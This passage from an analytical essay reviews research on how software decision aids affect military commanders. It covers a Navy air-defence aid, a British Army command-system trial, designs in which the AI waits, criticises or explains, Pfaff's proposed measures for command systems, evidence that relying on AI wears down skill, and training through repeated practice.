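Other results were less impressive. The researchers had expected teams with the aid to delay provocative steps, such as warning an aircraft or illuminating it with radar, but the aid made no difference to how many aircraft they warned or illuminated. Some of the experts replied that a commander with a good grasp of the situation might rightly hold back, but in that case the teams with the aid should have warned or illuminated fewer aircraft. These teams also spent less time telling each other speeds and altitudes, but didn't talk more about an aircraft's possible intent.

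The officers liked the aid and rated its usefulness at almost 6 out of 7. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at it 66% of the time. The officers disliked the coloured squares, which the designers then dropped. The officers also asked to be able to override the computer's priorities and threat assessments, which suggests they didn't always agree with those priorities and assessments.

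The same officers did better with the aid than without it, which is good evidence that an aid can help experts without proposing a plan. But only eight teams took part, the people who built the aid also tested it, and they couldn't tell which panels had helped. They report no scenario in which the computer's own assessment was wrong, so the test doesn't show whether a list of evidence and assumptions would have saved an airliner. They also didn't compare the aid with one that recommended courses of action, so the improvement supports only the half of the 1985 prediction about aids to situation awareness.

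### When the picture is wrong

The Navy's aid got its information straight from the program that ran the simulation, but real headquarters must rely on reports that arrive late or contradict each other. *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2009) describes the effects of such reports during a three-week field trial of a new British Army system. Six analysts watched the staffs of a brigade and a battlegroup (a smaller force under the brigade) plan and fight simulated land battles.

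The system was supposed to replace paper maps, whiteboards and plastic stickers with electronic maps, planning tools and a live picture of the battle. It didn't generate courses of action. The staff found the screens too small and coarse to show towns, rivers and roads clearly, and the planning tools were slow and confusing. They mostly went back to paper maps to work out what was going on. They also worked from paper when choosing courses of action, so the system had little effect on that choice.

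During the battle, the radio network gave speech priority over position data, and some positions on the screen were up to twenty minutes out of date. With that delay, a vehicle driving at 30 km/h could be ten kilometres from where the screen showed it. The screen once showed an anti-tank group ahead of the reconnaissance troops it was supposed to be following, and the chief of staff suggested ordering the group back. He and the operations officer argued about whether the screen was right, radioed the group, and decided that the group was in the correct place. The operations officer then found a second icon for the same group elsewhere on the map.

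Salmon and colleagues conclude that the system made decisions slower, harder and more prone to error. They had no second headquarters working on paper for comparison, and the staff were new to the software, so the trial can't show how much of the trouble would have gone away with practice. It does show that giving commanders a picture instead of a plan isn't automatically safer, because a commander who relies on a screen to recognise a situation will misjudge it if the screen is wrong.

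The staff caught the error about the anti-tank group, probably because they had stopped trusting the screen. A more reliable system would have been wrong less often, but the staff might not have picked up the radio to check when it was.

Salmon and colleagues first write that technology should concentrate on helping staffs diagnose the situation, since the course of action becomes obvious once the diagnosis is right. Later they doubt that software can help much with diagnosis, which depends heavily on experience, and they expect more from tools that wargame courses of action. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and their trial doesn't settle which is right, because the system they watched supported diagnosis badly and didn't attempt wargaming. Armies have since used AI in ways closer to the second view.

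### Making the machine wait, criticise or explain

If an army does want software that produces plans, it can have the commander commit to an idea of her own before she sees them. The veterinary radiologists who did this accepted less of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and took no longer overall. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these arrangements than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this acceptance the most.

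A brigade commander probably won't behave exactly like someone swapping ingredients on a website, but the dislike is still a practical problem because officers who find a step annoying will type anything to get past it. A commander could write two sentences in a minute, one on what she thinks the enemy is doing and one on what she expects next, whereas a full plan might take an hour. The flight-planning results suggest that a vague idea offers little protection, so two sentences may be too few. Researchers could test fairly cheaply how much she needs to write.

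In a second design, the machine criticises the commander's plan without showing its own. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested such a critic in the 1990s with 32 blood bank technologists, who had to identify antibodies in patients' blood. The technologists did the work themselves, and the software alerted them only when they seemed to be making a mistake. Those with the critic made far fewer errors than those without it. They also did no worse on a case the software couldn't handle well, the kind of case where a machine that gives answers tends to do the most damage.

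Criticism suits a commander who works by recognition, since she has already thought of an action and wants to know what is wrong with it. It also takes little of her time before she has a plan. In the staff college wargame, the AI acted as a critic when it detected the fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed. But blood tests have known rules, so a critic can detect when somebody breaks one, while the rules for surprising an enemy are much less clear. Software that judges a plan by how far it departs from the option it ranks highest would keep flagging the ford until the commander chose the bridge. She would then have adopted the machine's option, although it was never presented to her as one.

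The machine could also show several options without ranking them, so that the commander couldn't simply take number one. But one option still has to be at the top of the screen, and the shoppers in the stocking experiment preferred the pair on the far right without realizing that its position had influenced them. The software could shuffle the plans for each user, so that at least the same plan wouldn't always benefit from its position.

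Hiding the ranking also withholds information from the commander. In the Swedish program's hardest case, only two of the 51 groups of placements contained one that would stop the attack. If the screen showed ten unranked groups, at least eight would contain no placement that stops the attack, and the commander would be back to comparing options to work out which. No well-known experiment compares ranked and unranked battle plans, so the case for leaving out the ranks rests on evidence of how people behave in shops and online.

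Explaining the plan can backfire, because an explanation that argues for an answer gives people another reason to agree with it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. When the AI explained its answers, people became more likely to accept them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

A more useful explanation for a commander would state which cues the plan depends on and what should happen next if the plan is sound. The plan to rush the bridge might come with a note that it depends on the guards having no explosives, and that they should call for reinforcements within a few minutes. If the guards run instead, she gets the warning she would have got from her own expectancies. The Navy's basis for assessment came close to this because it listed assumptions, but it applied to aircraft,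 not plans, and nobody measured its effect separately.

Some planning software could produce such expectations easily. The Swedish program has already simulated the battle, so it could show where each enemy platoon should be at a given time and alert the commander when one isn't there. A language model would have more difficulty, because it can write a sensible list of cues whether or not they had anything to do with its plan. The commander could still check the list against events, but she wouldn't learn much from it about how the model had reached its answer.

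### Pfaff's tests for command systems

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) proposes ways to judge whether a command system fits the people and the war it is for. He watched the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI for targeting over four years. He wants systems to build on what people are good at, such as noticing patterns, reading context and guessing at explanations. He also thinks displays should make uncertainty visible without overwhelming the user.

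His opening example shows how this could work. Software detects that a group of enemy vehicles has spread out too widely for defence and too irregularly for an attack, and flags this as odd. The soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They then set the software to look for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. The software supplies a cue the soldiers might have missed, and the soldiers do the recognising. In the river example, an aid of this kind would have pointed out the engineers at the bridge and left the commander to think of the trap.

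Pfaff proposes three groups of measures. The first covers how well the system represents the battlefield, the second how good its hypotheses are, and the third whether its output leads to good decisions and improves with feedback. To judge how plausible a hypothesis is, for example, people would list the competing explanations and score how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. The Navy's panel did much the same for a single aircraft.

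Some of the measures need more thought. To judge how well software spots anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the software catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Suppose there are 12 real anomalies. Program A raises 40 alerts and catches 10 of the anomalies, with 30 false alarms and two misses, so it scores 20/52, or 0.38. Program B raises 10 alerts and catches five anomalies, with five false alarms and seven misses, so it scores 10/22, or 0.45. B scores higher, although it misses more than half of the anomalies. The score counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom true in war. A commander worried about walking into a trap would probably prefer A, while one whose staff has more alerts than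 it can handle might prefer B.

Pfaff offers his measures as a framework and doesn't report an experiment showing that they improve units' decisions. Several also depend on the commander's judgment of what is useful or plausible. A commander whose judgment has worsened from years of relying on the machine may rate it highly.

### What approving plans does to skill

Officers learn to recognise situations by making decisions, predicting what will happen and seeing whether they were right. An officer who approves a machine's plan also sees the result, but he learns less from it because he has no prediction of his own to correct if the plan fails, and can't tell whether his own idea would have worked better if it succeeds. After fifty approvals, he may have a good sense of when to trust the software without having learned much more about how battles go.

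Pfaff takes this danger seriously, citing John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and their own abilities fade. He compares this to the story of ancient hunters who killed only the largest male gazelles to keep the herd going. Over generations, the gazelles shrank until they were hardly worth hunting. Similarly, an army that saves staff time by letting software plan could run short of the experienced officers it needs to check the software.

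The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot these growths in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared 1,443 examinations, all done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

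Experienced doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, which can be fatal if missed, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were about 31% lower.

The study has a serious weakness, because the researchers couldn't randomly choose when AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The centres were doing far more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired doctors may find less. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to searching less carefully,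 because the software usually drew their eyes to the right place.

In contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls Okumura and colleagues' findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal. So even for this one task, doctors disagree about whether AI wears down skill or builds it.

Airline pilots may be a better guide to which skills fade first. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew the plane did worse at these tasks.

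A commander's work consists almost entirely of the things those pilots found hard. The study was small and didn't follow the same pilots over time, so it can't prove that automation caused the trouble. But the link with wandering minds suggests that a person who keeps thinking along with the machine may keep the skill. An officer could do this by making his own prediction before approving a plan.

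### More practice than service provides

Most officers get very little practice in commanding real battles, so they may have less skill to lose than a fire captain would if a machine took over their planning in war. The same technology could give them far more practice in peacetime. At the pace of the AI-assisted game at the US Army staff college, a group that played one afternoon a week could complete about 200 rounds a year and see the result of each.

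Go shows that experts can learn from a machine that is better than they are. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved significantly after programs became stronger than any human in 2016, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement may have come from memorising the programs' opening moves. But professionals compete without the machine, so they have to be able to choose moves themselves, and at home they can compare their choices with the program's.

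The US Navy's Topgun fighter school is also an encouraging example from war. The Navy opened it in 1969 after disappointing results over Vietnam. Pilots fought mock battles against instructors who flew like the enemy, then went over every fight in detail. Before the school opened, the Navy had shot down roughly two enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat. When the air war resumed in the early 1970s, that figure rose to about twelve, while the Air Force, which then had no such school, stayed near two. The Navy's later figure comes from few fights, and equipment had also changed, but the difference is hard to dismiss.

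Topgun trained pilots under conditions that make intuition trustworthy, since they made many decisions and quickly learned what was wrong with them. The Navy's researchers tried something similar with their air-defence aid. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes using the aid to replay a scenario after a team had finished. The instructor could stop at a difficult moment, such as when an aircraft was close enough to fire but had not yet left its own country's airspace, and ask how the team would handle it next time. This let officers see what they had missed without the aid making the decision for them.

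Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight teams that had both the aid and the training with eight that had neither. Five earlier teams had used the aid alone, which could help separate its effect from that of the training. The researchers chose training in decision making and teamwork over a full programme that would have taken more than 12 hours, because the Navy's school couldn't spare the time. Armies that hope for 200 rounds of practice a year will also have trouble finding the time.

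Playing more rounds doesn't help if the game is unrealistic. An officer who beat the Swedish simulation every week would learn that enemies are predictable, and one who trained with the staff college's AI might learn to overrate his own side. Instructors could check for this by occasionally having officers play the same problem against human opponents. If officers who do well against the software lose to people, they have learned to recognise patterns specific to the software.
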